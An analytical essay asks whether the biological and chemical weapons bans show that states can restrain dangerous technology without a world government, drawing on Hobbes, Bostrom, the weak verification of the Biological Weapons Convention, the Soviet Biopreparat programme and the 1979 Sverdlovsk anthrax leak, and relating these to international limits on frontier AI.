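# Biological and chemical weapons bans as evidence that dangerous technology can be restrained without a world government

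## The argument about order without a sovereign

Nearly every state has signed treaties renouncing biological and chemical weapons, and nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. A sovereign is an authority strong enough to force everyone under it to keep their agreements. States have no sovereign above them, so nobody can enforce these promises the way a court enforces a lease. The United Nations is not a sovereign because any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action against itself.

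People now cite these treaties as evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence. Some hold that states will never reliably limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) by agreement, because each would have reason to cheat and nobody could stop it. They conclude that a single authority would have to control it. Others answer that nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, even without a world government. A sceptic can reply that the record is worse for other weapons, since the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons and states have continued to use chemical ones.

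### Covenants and swords

The classic statement of the idea that agreements need an enforcer is in *Leviathan* (1651), by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes imagined people living without a government. They can see that they would all be better off at peace, and they can even agree on terms, but whoever keeps a bargain first risks getting nothing in return, and there is no judge to complain to. "Where there is no common power, there is no law," Hobbes wrote. The line that later writers quote most, "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words", is in *Part II*. His remedy was a ruler whom everyone fears more than they fear one another.

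Hobbes thought that kingdoms behave much as families did before there were governments. In his account, fear of invasion drives them to expand and to weaken their neighbours, openly or in secret, and this is just if they have no other way to be safe.

Hobbes accepted that people without a sovereign will follow the rules of decent conduct when they want to and can do so safely. He argued that they still lack security, because nobody can count on the others to keep wanting to follow them. This is a weaker claim than "agreements without an enforcer never hold", and much of the modern dispute depends on which of the two claims someone is defending.

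The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot watch their own people closely enough to stop every illegal act, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake, and people and governments act from a wide mix of motives. The hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves that condition. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

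Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario is the case closest to Hobbes. Suppose a weapon lets whoever attacks first survive more or less unharmed, while whoever waits is destroyed. Every state would prefer that nobody attacked, yet each has reason to go first, if only from fear that another will. Bostrom lists advances in biological weapons and in AI among the developments that might one day create such incentives, and thinks it plausible that states would fail to hold back without effective global governance. With such governance the solution becomes trivial, because a global authority could forbid every state to use the technology destructively and inspect as intrusively as necessary. Bostrom also describes a milder version involving AI, in which a leading developer must choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

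Biological weapons raise a further problem, because a small group might be able to release an agent that kills billions. One state that failed to police its territory would then endanger all the others, so the world would need both close surveillance inside states and an authority above them. Bostrom recommends strengthening the biological weapons treaty and maintaining the global taboo on these weapons, but he considers these partial measures that cover some scenarios and may not last.

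Bostrom's argument is more conditional than people who cite it tend to suggest. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and declines to say whether strong global governance would be desirable overall, since a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better one. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, Immanuel Kant stopped short of advocating a world state because of a similar fear that its subjects would have no foreign power to rescue them from a tyrant and nowhere to flee.

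A single superpower could also provide the authority Bostrom has in mind, if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. AI might produce such a power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could gain such a lead that it became a world government in practice. The note advises on how to prepare for that outcome but doesn't argue that anyone should want it. The Slow Panic's *Lev-AI-athan*, a newsletter essay, describes the idea in openly Hobbesian terms, as an AI enforcer with a monopoly on certain decisive capabilities.

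### The reply from nuclear weapons

Hobbes's conclusion had respectable support in the years after Hiroshima. Albert Einstein, the University of Chicago president Robert Hutchins and the columnist Dorothy Thompson all called for an immediate world state, arguing that nothing else could prevent a third world war fought with atomic bombs. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* recounts that as late as 1950, *Reader's Digest* was serialising a book by an advocate of world government while a Senate subcommittee considered motions in favour of world federalism.

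Governments had by then made one similar attempt. In 1946 American officials drew up a plan to transfer atomic materials and know-how to a United Nations agency with powers of inspection. Campbell Craig explains its failure in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors drawn largely from the West while the United States still held its bombs. The version that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations also removed the Soviet veto over punishment, which Stalin would not accept. American officials had lost interest in the plan too, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff held that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough. Anyone who wants a sovereign over states faces this difficulty, because states have to create it through an agreement that no sovereign yet exists to enforce.

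Hans Morgenthau was a leading realist, one of the scholars who explain international politics by power and interest, which made him an unlikely supporter of world government. Yet around 1960 he and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr decided that thermonuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, though neither could say how to create one. *Hans Morgenthau and the World State* (Speer, 1968) sets out Morgenthau's reasoning: permanent peace requires a world state, a world state requires a world community, and a world community can't form until diplomats have eased the tensions between states. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at one point proposed waging war on the Soviet Union as a quicker route to a world state.

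No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and only nine have any. The reply to Hobbes is therefore that states have avoided nuclear war for eighty-one years without the world state that Morgenthau's generation thought necessary. Craig still thinks that only a world state can solve the problem for good, but agrees about what has held so far. Nuclear states refrain because they fear retaliation, and no institution above them could stop them if they did not. The theorist Kenneth Waltz went further, concluding that nuclear deterrence is the major cause of peace between great powers. An article on the website E-IR quotes this conclusion and notes that it fits oddly with Waltz's 1959 argument that war occurs because nothing exists to prevent it. Other scholars give more credit to stigma, a shared belief that a weapon is illegitimate however useful it is.

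If deterrence is the right explanation, peace still depends on the threat of force, as Hobbes thought it must, but nuclear states have kept that force themselves instead of surrendering it to a common power. This answers the claim that only a sovereign can keep the peace, but it depends on the victim being able to hit back.

The same record now supports proposals for restraining AI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the American lead in AI with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and argues for a détente between Washington and Beijing built on AI arms control. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues from national interest that no country gains from building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every government believed that, a treaty would need little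 policing. Hobbes's problem begins when one government thinks it can build such AI safely, or thinks a rival is about to build it.

### Three kinds of restraint and three treaties

Restraint means that a state chooses not to develop a weapon it could build, gives up a stock it could keep, or keeps the stock but does not use it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort agreements along similar lines: some block access to the underlying technology, some ban making or storing a weapon, some cap how many a state may have, and some only govern its use in war.

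States can refrain from using a weapon without limiting how much of it they build. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to develop and store them. According to Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018), both sides in the Second World War manufactured tens of thousands of tons of these weapons but never used them on the European battlefield.

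Three later treaties reach further back than use:

- The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons. It has no inspectors.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), opened in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans developing, making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and obliges its members to destroy their stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects them.
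- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened in 1968 and in force since 1970, commits every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China not to acquire nuclear weapons, and commits all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members without the weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to making them.

People who cite the nuclear record against Hobbes usually mean that the nine states that built and kept nuclear weapons have not used them in war since 1945. That is weak evidence about whether states would decline to build something, and with AI the building may be the dangerous part. In Bostrom's example of a race between developers, launching the system too early causes the harm, even if no one later decides to attack.

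### Possible, but how often?

The objection is that the chemical and biological weapons bans have not reliably prevented attacks or secret weapons programmes. Carnegie Council points out that only one country has used nuclear weapons, while chemical weapons have been used in almost every decade since they appeared in the First World War. Chemical attacks have continued under the CWC, even though it has 193 member states and a staff of inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a member of the BWC.

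Robert Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that both treaties matter despite the violations. Scientists cannot admit to working on biological weapons, almost no government claims to have them, and the weapons probably count for much less in world affairs than they otherwise would, though Trager concedes that nobody can observe what states would have built without the ban. Trager also calls the two treaties an easier case for arms control than autonomous weapons, because some powerful states thought they had more effective weapons available. That makes the violations a more worrying precedent, because a ban on something states badly want is less likely to hold than a ban on weapons they can easily do without.

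The records differ, and they bear on two separate questions: whether restraint without a sovereign is possible, and whether it is reliable. One clear exception is enough to refute the claim that it is impossible, though it shows little about whether the next attempt will succeed. Nuclear non-use is such an exception. Bostrom mentions another in a footnote, the Montreal Protocol, under which states dealt successfully with the depletion of the ozone layer. But Bostrom's objection, and Hobbes's when read carefully, is that such restraint is unreliable, not that it is impossible.

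Judging reliability requires counting the failures too, and anyone who picks the nuclear case because it went well leaves them out. Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to control weapons, from ancient prohibitions to limits on cluster munitions. They found that arms control is the exception among states and that few agreements have no violations. They still count an agreement as a success if it changes what states do, which seems fair for most weapons.

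Even the nuclear record, at eighty-one years without use, is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear use were an independent 1 per cent each year, there would still be about a 44 per cent chance of going eighty-one years without it, so the record cannot rule out that risk. Over the next hundred years, the same risk would amount to a 63 per cent chance of at least one use. Informed people disagree widely about the true figure. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of getting through the Cold War without nuclear war. He also cites President Kennedy's view that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war. Waltz and the political scientist John Mueller thought the danger was very low all along.

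The failures do not prove the case for a sovereign either. A broken treaty does not show that a world government could have come into being or would have caught the violation, and murders still happen under national governments that have police. The more important question is how many violations the world can withstand. A chemical attack may kill hundreds or thousands of people, and a ban that most states keep most of the time is well worth having. Such a ban would not be enough if a single violation could do the kind of damage Bostrom has in mind.

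## How the Biological Weapons Convention works without inspectors

The BWC has fifteen articles and fits on a few pages. Its members, now 189 states, promise in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such germs or toxins for hostile purposes. Article II gave members nine months to destroy what they had or convert it to peaceful use, and Article III forbids helping anyone else get such weapons.

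### A ban on purposes

Article I bans germs according to the purpose they are meant for, instead of listing forbidden ones. The ban therefore covers organisms that nobody could make in 1972, whereas a list would have gone out of date. It also lets scientists keep dangerous organisms to make vaccines against them, which a list would have outlawed.

The drawback is that biotechnology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that the same equipment and processes can yield a medicine or a weapon, so an observer can't immediately tell which one a laboratory is working on. Some specialists therefore believe that true verification (gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement) may be impossible for this treaty, though that probably goes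 too far. The words "in quantities" help in some cases, because a government would struggle to explain a very large stock of an agent with little medical use. They help much less with research, where the amounts are small whatever the aim.

Defensive work is especially hard to judge, because a state that wants to protect its soldiers has to study the weapons it fears. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small production plant to find out what an enemy could do. The United States had left these projects out of its declarations under the treaty. Officials called them defensive, and they may well have been. Critics pointed out that Article I allows states to keep agents for protective purposes but makes no such exception for weapons. An inspector visiting either project would have seen much the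 same things as in the early stages of an offensive programme.

### Where a complaint goes

A member that suspects another of cheating can start with Article V, which commits members to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Since 1986 any member has been able to call a formal meeting of all the others, but only Cuba and Russia have done so.

Cuba's complaint concerned an American government crop-duster that flew over the island in October 1996 on its way to Grand Cayman. The crew of a Cuban airliner saw it release some kind of mist. Two months later a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, turned up in potato fields in Matanzas, a province on the plane's route. Cuba accused the United States of a biological attack. The American government replied that the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to the airliner, and that the insect was already spreading through the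 Caribbean.

The members met in Geneva in August 1997. Ian Soutar, a British diplomat, chaired the meeting, and a dozen governments then sent in written views. Soutar reported in December that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had made it impossible to reach a definitive conclusion. The members could hear from both governments, but they had no power to send an entomologist to Matanzas or examine the aircraft, and the flight had taken place ten months before they met.

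Russia asked for its meeting in June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine, alleging that the United States was running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine answered that these were public health and veterinary laboratories, which an American programme for securing dangerous materials had openly supported for years. Fluegel describes the Russian campaign as disinformation. The members met that September and could not agree on any finding.

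Russia then became the first state to use Article VI. Under this article, a member of the convention can take a complaint, with whatever evidence it has, to the UN Security Council, and all members of the convention promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. An investigation needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia proposed a commission of Council members. On 2 November 2022, Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten abstained.

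That vote is poor evidence of the veto's effect, because a proposal with only two supporters would have failed without it. The veto probably matters more because it discourages governments from bringing complaints at all. American officials publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty in the 1980s but never took the matter to the Council, where the Soviet Union could have blocked any inquiry. Article VI is the closest the BWC comes to Hobbes's common power, but the five states with a veto can use it to exempt themselves and their friends.

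The one way around the Security Council is through the UN Secretary-General, who can investigate an alleged attack with biological weapons at the request of any UN member. This power covers only use, so it does not help against a state that is secretly developing or storing the weapons.

### Why governments signed it anyway

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, though no treaty required it to. He extended the decision to toxins three months later.

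The decision followed a review by the National Security Council. Officials and scientific advisers had concluded that germs were a poor weapon for a country like the United States because they act slowly and unpredictably and can spread to the attacker's own side. Nor did the country need germs to answer a germ attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled that when he asked whether to keep a few germs as a deterrent, Nixon answered, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." A less obvious argument was that biological weapons might give small, poor states some of the destructive power that the United States had bought at great expense, so the country had an interest in making such weapons disreputable.

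Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale and still valued them, so a joint ban would have stalled over inspection. The British draft would at least have let the Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban until March 1971. That August, it and the United States submitted identical drafts that left all complaints to the Security Council.

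The Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors. The United States was willing to do without them because it had already given up its biological weapons and expected to lose little if another country cheated. This reasoning was sensible, but it assumed that other governments shared the American view of the weapons. The Soviet leadership did not, and it hid much of its biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

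Most states seem to have behaved better. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from the treaty's meetings, notes that biological weapons spread less widely over the past half-century than many commentators had feared, and gives the BWC much of the credit. The treaty may deserve it, but if Nixon's advisers were right about the weapon, many of these states would have gone without it anyway. Because members can break the treaty unobserved, outsiders have little means of telling the two explanations apart.

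### Declarations that nobody checks

Members first tried to repair the convention in 1986, when they agreed to submit annual declarations called confidence-building measures. The forms cover subjects such as high-security laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Members last changed the forms in 2011, and only slightly, according to a United Nations briefing to delegates in August 2025.

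Members have no legal duty to file declarations. They call the declarations "politically binding" but disagree about whether that means anything more than encouragement. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, an academic study of the system, reports that 2021 was the first year in which more than half of members filed. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, cites a 2025 report by the treaty's support unit that recorded declarations from 113 states, about 60 per cent of members. Of those states, 74 restricted access to their declarations, so the public can read 39, or those of roughly one member in five.

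Whether a state submits its declaration is weak evidence of whether it complies with the convention. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) describes a discussion in which Bhutan attributed missing declarations more to a lack of resources than to a lack of political will, and other delegations agreed. But the Soviet Union took part in the exchange of declarations while Biopreparat was at work. Delegates at the same discussion accepted that declarations can promote compliance but cannot be used to assess it, because they were not designed for that.

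The treaty also has very few people to read the forms that member states submit. Its Implementation Support Unit, which dates from 2006, organises meetings and collects the forms but has no mandate to analyse them. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists a chief, four officers and an intern as the unit's staff at that meeting. The treaty costs roughly 2 million dollars a year to run. The OPCW, its chemical counterpart, has about 500 staff and a budget of about 80 million euros. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the treaty's 2022 review conference, complained to delegates of "a complete imbalance" between the danger and what governments were willing to spend on it.

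More money would help the support unit with translation, training and following up on late forms, but the unit still could not carry out inspections like the OPCW's. OPCW inspectors can enter factories because states granted them that right in the CWC, and BWC members have never granted such a right to anyone.

### The protocol that failed

The treaty's members came closest to adding verification in the 1990s. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts, later known as VEREX, whether verification was technically feasible. The experts met during 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, ranging from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting sites. They found that no measure would be enough alone but that some combinations could strengthen the treaty. The finding was technical and left open whether governments would accept the measures.

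Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have worked roughly as follows:

- States would have had to declare their biological defence programmes and certain other facilities, such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants.
- A new international organisation would have sent staff on announced visits to a random selection of the declared sites.
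- A member that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation, on declared or undeclared ground, which would have gone ahead if the organisation's governing council approved.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that further drafting would not make it acceptable. Mahley argued that the protocol would not help anyone verify compliance and would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons. He also argued that visits would put at risk defence secrets and the confidential information of companies in the American biotechnology industry, the largest in the world. The administration also feared that the protocol would weaken Western controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

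Both objections could be true, because visits could expose secrets and still fail to catch a cheat. An honest state would declare its laboratories and open them to visitors, while a dishonest one would keep its weapons work at undeclared sites.

Supporters of the protocol included the European Union and Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down. They answered that the protocol was meant to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that Washington was holding it to a standard nobody had set. A state with an undeclared site, they argued, would have had to worry about investigations that it does not face today. They also said the host could have protected its secrets by controlling what visitors saw, much as chemical companies already did during OPCW inspections. Some supporters added that American negotiators had themselves pushed to weaken the visits.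 The supporters seem to have the better case on deterrence, because even a modest chance of discovery is better than none. Whether secrets would have been safe is harder to judge, because nobody ever ran the system.

The talks ended because they required consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) recalls that several delegations wanted to carry on without the United States, and could have done so under a different rule. They might have produced a protocol with inspectors, but without access to American laboratories. It is debatable whether such a protocol would have been worth having, though other treaties have started without important states.

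American governments of both parties then avoided the subject for two decades. Sullivan (2021), in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*, was still urging delegations to drop "old all-or-nothing mindsets" and take practical steps to build countries' capacity against biological threats.

### The working group and the AI proposal

In December 2022 the members agreed to put verification back on the agenda. They set up a working group, open to all of them, to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally binding measures". Its seven topics include compliance and verification, scientific developments, and help for poorer members. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) restates that the group must adopt its conclusions by consensus, the rule that had stopped the protocol.

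On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a campaign to make states comply with the BWC, built around "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. Fluegel thought that AI would not solve the verification problem, but that diplomats should use the American interest while it lasted.

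They had few details to work with. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a long-standing observer of the treaty, reports that the White House published no plan and that the American delegation submitted no paper on the idea to the working group in December 2025. The delegation held a lunchtime event instead. The first question on the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" In a speech, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. DiNanno did not mention verification until the last paragraph of the speech, which was not about AI.

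Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a potentially useful one-year voluntary trial in which software would compare states' declarations with patents, publications, budgets and purchasing records, and analysts would follow up anomalies. It also identifies a serious bias. Since most declarations are restricted, a system that relied on public information would reveal most about states that publish a lot and least about those that publish nothing. Even with perfect data, an anomaly would only give one government a reason to ask another for an explanation. Checking that explanation would still require access to the laboratory, which the treaty gives nobody the right to demand.

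By August 2026 the proposal had had little visible effect on the negotiations. According to CBW Events' daily reports on that month's session, the American delegation questioned references to "legally-binding" verification and objected to accepting money from donors outside the membership. The reports mention no American plan for AI.

By the end of 2025, when it was supposed to finish, the working group had agreed on about half of its draft report, and members gave it three more weeks of meetings in 2026. At the end of August, the support unit calculated that delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. That figure overstates the progress, because every paragraph remains provisional until the members adopt the whole report, and the remaining 6.5 per cent contains some of their oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep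 Up* (2026) highlights the dispute over exports, in which some states want easier access to biological materials and technology while others insist on their right to refuse a sale. Delegations also disagree about whether the bodies that follow the working group should need consensus to make decisions.

Russia and Iran have raised the most persistent objections. Russia has also blocked substantive discussion at the treaty's annual meetings since 2022, in a dispute over how observers may take part. The December 2025 meeting was scheduled for three days but closed on the first.

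The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. In a message to the group, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the treaty still had no means of verifying compliance and no permanent body to follow the science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Bencini warned in August that without agreement the process risked "imploding", and some delegates have begun to talk quietly about moving the work to a different forum. Guthrie, in the CBW Events reports, thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. The next two review conferences are in 2027 and 2032.

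Adopting the draft would also bring only modest gains. It would create one standing mechanism to review scientific developments and another to organise assistance between members. It would also set up another working group, again open to all members, to discuss what verification measures might be possible. That would return members to roughly the stage they had reached in 1995, when they began negotiating the protocol.

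## The Soviet programme that ran under the treaty

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while it negotiated the ban. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and reports that a top-secret decree of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty and, with the United States and Britain, became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep its official papers. The programme continued until at least 1992.

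### How the decision came about

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was small and unproductive. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, had kept modern genetics out of Soviet biology until 1964, and few Soviet microbiologists understood the methods that Western laboratories were developing. Some officials in the Ministry of Defence thought that a country with a growing nuclear arsenal did not need biological weapons, and Nixon's advisers were making much the same argument in Washington.

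The argument failed in Moscow, mainly because of two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist, became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and then a scientific adviser to the Politburo, the party committee that ruled the country. He reportedly sent the party leadership a memorandum arguing that national defence required biological weapons based on the new genetics. General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme since the 1950s, made the case inside the General Staff. Persuading the General Staff mattered more than persuading politicians, because the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, disliked military questions and left most decisions about weapons to the Ministry of Defence.

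This account is based largely on interviews with scientists who worked in the civilian part of the programme. Russia keeps the official documents closed, and the scientists did not have the clearance to know what the leadership discussed.

### Biopreparat and the military sites

The Ministry of Defence had its own closed institutes, including those at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and set up a new directorate to run the enlarged programme. Biopreparat worked alongside them, posing as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The agriculture ministry worked on weapons against crops and livestock, and the health ministry and the Academy of Sciences contributed research.

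Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any Biopreparat site. That was enough to give each institute an innocent reason to own its equipment. Biopreparat also told staff without clearance that their institute did civilian research, and told others that it was working on defence against germ attack. Only those with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was weapons.

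Estimates of the programme's size come mainly from defectors and from the Western specialists who spoke to them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives staff figures from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. They differ somewhat from Davis's:

| | Davis | Issues in Science and Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 52 under Biopreparat, with military sites extra | 47 non-military sites across several ministries, and 5 military ones |
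| Biopreparat staff | At least 50,000 | About 40,000, of whom 9,000 were scientists and engineers |
| Ministry of Defence staff | About 15,000 | About 15,000 |
| Agriculture ministry staff | No separate figure | About 10,000 |
| Total | At least 65,000 | About 70,000 |

The totals are close, and Davis may have included people whom Alibek assigned to other ministries, which would explain the gap in the Biopreparat figures. Neither total is a count of weapons scientists, because most of the employees were technicians and support staff. Davis's 52 sites also include workshops and garages. Davis puts the cost of Biopreparat's first fifteen years at 1.5 billion roubles or more, which was a lot for biology but modest compared with spending on nuclear weapons.

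### Why the Soviet Union broke a treaty it had helped to write

Many of the programme's scientists heard the same justification at the time, that the United States was cheating too. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed former weapons scientists, who all recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them this. Davis also thinks Moscow never believed Washington would be foolish enough to give up a working weapon.

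American openness did little to change this. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that the United States was turning over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets also suspected that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies, which no such tour could disprove. Because the treaty provided no inspectors, the United States had no good way to show that it was being honest.

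In the late 1960s the American government began a deception operation that fed the Soviet Union false hints of a secret American biological weapons programme. It continued until 1971, well after Nixon had renounced the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, quotes their description of the operation as "a horrendous mistake". The timing fits the Soviet decision well, but the Politburo papers that have come to light do not mention the false hints, and none of the former insiders who have talked to researchers had heard of them. The operation probably strengthened an existing suspicion, but there is no good evidence that it did more.

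It is also doubtful that the people at the top fully shared the suspicion. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence saw enough raw reporting to know that the American programme had ended. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for the weapons they wanted. Smirnov wanted to save his programme, and the claim of a secret American effort was his best argument.

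Ovchinnikov seems to have mainly wanted money for science. Several former colleagues thought that he cared little about weapons and wanted funds and influence for Soviet biology. He is supposed to have said that the party leadership would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the remark may be apocryphal.

Secrecy helped both men, because anyone who might have called the programme a waste of money or warned of a diplomatic disaster was unlikely to hear of it. Zilinskas notes that the programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons, because the treaty was about to make it illegal, and that very few people even in the General Staff knew about it.

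The military purpose is harder to establish. The General Staff believed that it lagged behind the United States in strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union had fought border clashes with China in 1969, so it could have argued that it needed an extra weapon. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not determine the programme's intended targets in some 900 pages. A programme this large without a clear use looks more like the product of bureaucratic ambition than of a war plan, though the closed archives might show otherwise.

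Cheating also carried little risk. No inspector could visit, and Western governments had largely stopped looking. Davis says these governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after 1972, and that as late as 1979 a senior British official called the threat from biological weapons "nebulous". But every other member could have cheated just as safely, and most seem not to have. The low risk explains why the Soviet leadership felt able to approve the programme, but the wish to have it came from a scientist and a general with much to gain, and from a rivalry that made their warnings about the United States sound plausible.

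### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat. They put up posters warning against uninspected meat and confiscated it at checkpoints on roads into the city, and police shot stray dogs. The KGB seized the hospital records.

The first report in the West appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001) recounts how American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation called Compound 19, and signs that the defence minister had visited the city. The analysts concluded that anthrax had escaped from a weapons facility.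 The Soviet news agency Tass answered the accusation in March 1980 with an article titled "A Germ of Lying".

Some distinguished American scientists found the meat story believable. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to look at the evidence. In the Statecraft interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson explains that textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of five to seven days, yet people in Sverdlovsk had fallen ill over about six weeks. A cloud from a laboratory would have passed in a day, but bad meat kept in refrigerators could go on infecting people. An American physicist living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The Reagan administration also damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators could not substantiate.

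Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in biology, went to Moscow in 1986 and wrote that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. Two years later, Soviet physicians toured the United States with a detailed version in which 79 people had caught intestinal anthrax from meat and 17 the skin form. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He now says he had no firm belief either way and always thought somebody needed to go there.

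Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, told the newspaper that he and his colleagues had recognised the meat story as "utter nonsense" from the pattern and timing of the cases. They still spent months seizing and testing meat.

Meselson could not get permission to visit until the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team went to the city in June 1992 and August 1993 and published its results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Without the hospital records, the researchers pieced the outbreak together from gravestones, pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies, lists from hospitals, and a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up from KGB files to compensate families. Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist, directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with survivors or their families.

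The team documented 77 cases and 66 deaths, then asked where each patient had been during working hours in the first week of April. The researchers could establish this for 66 patients, 60 of whom had been inside a strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

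The dates supported the same conclusion. Five of the patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it that began on Monday 2 April. Records from the local airport showed that the wind blew along the line for most of that day and hardly ever did so again that month. A single release on 2 April could explain even the deaths in mid-May, because older experiments on monkeys had shown that anthrax can stay dormant in the lungs for many weeks.

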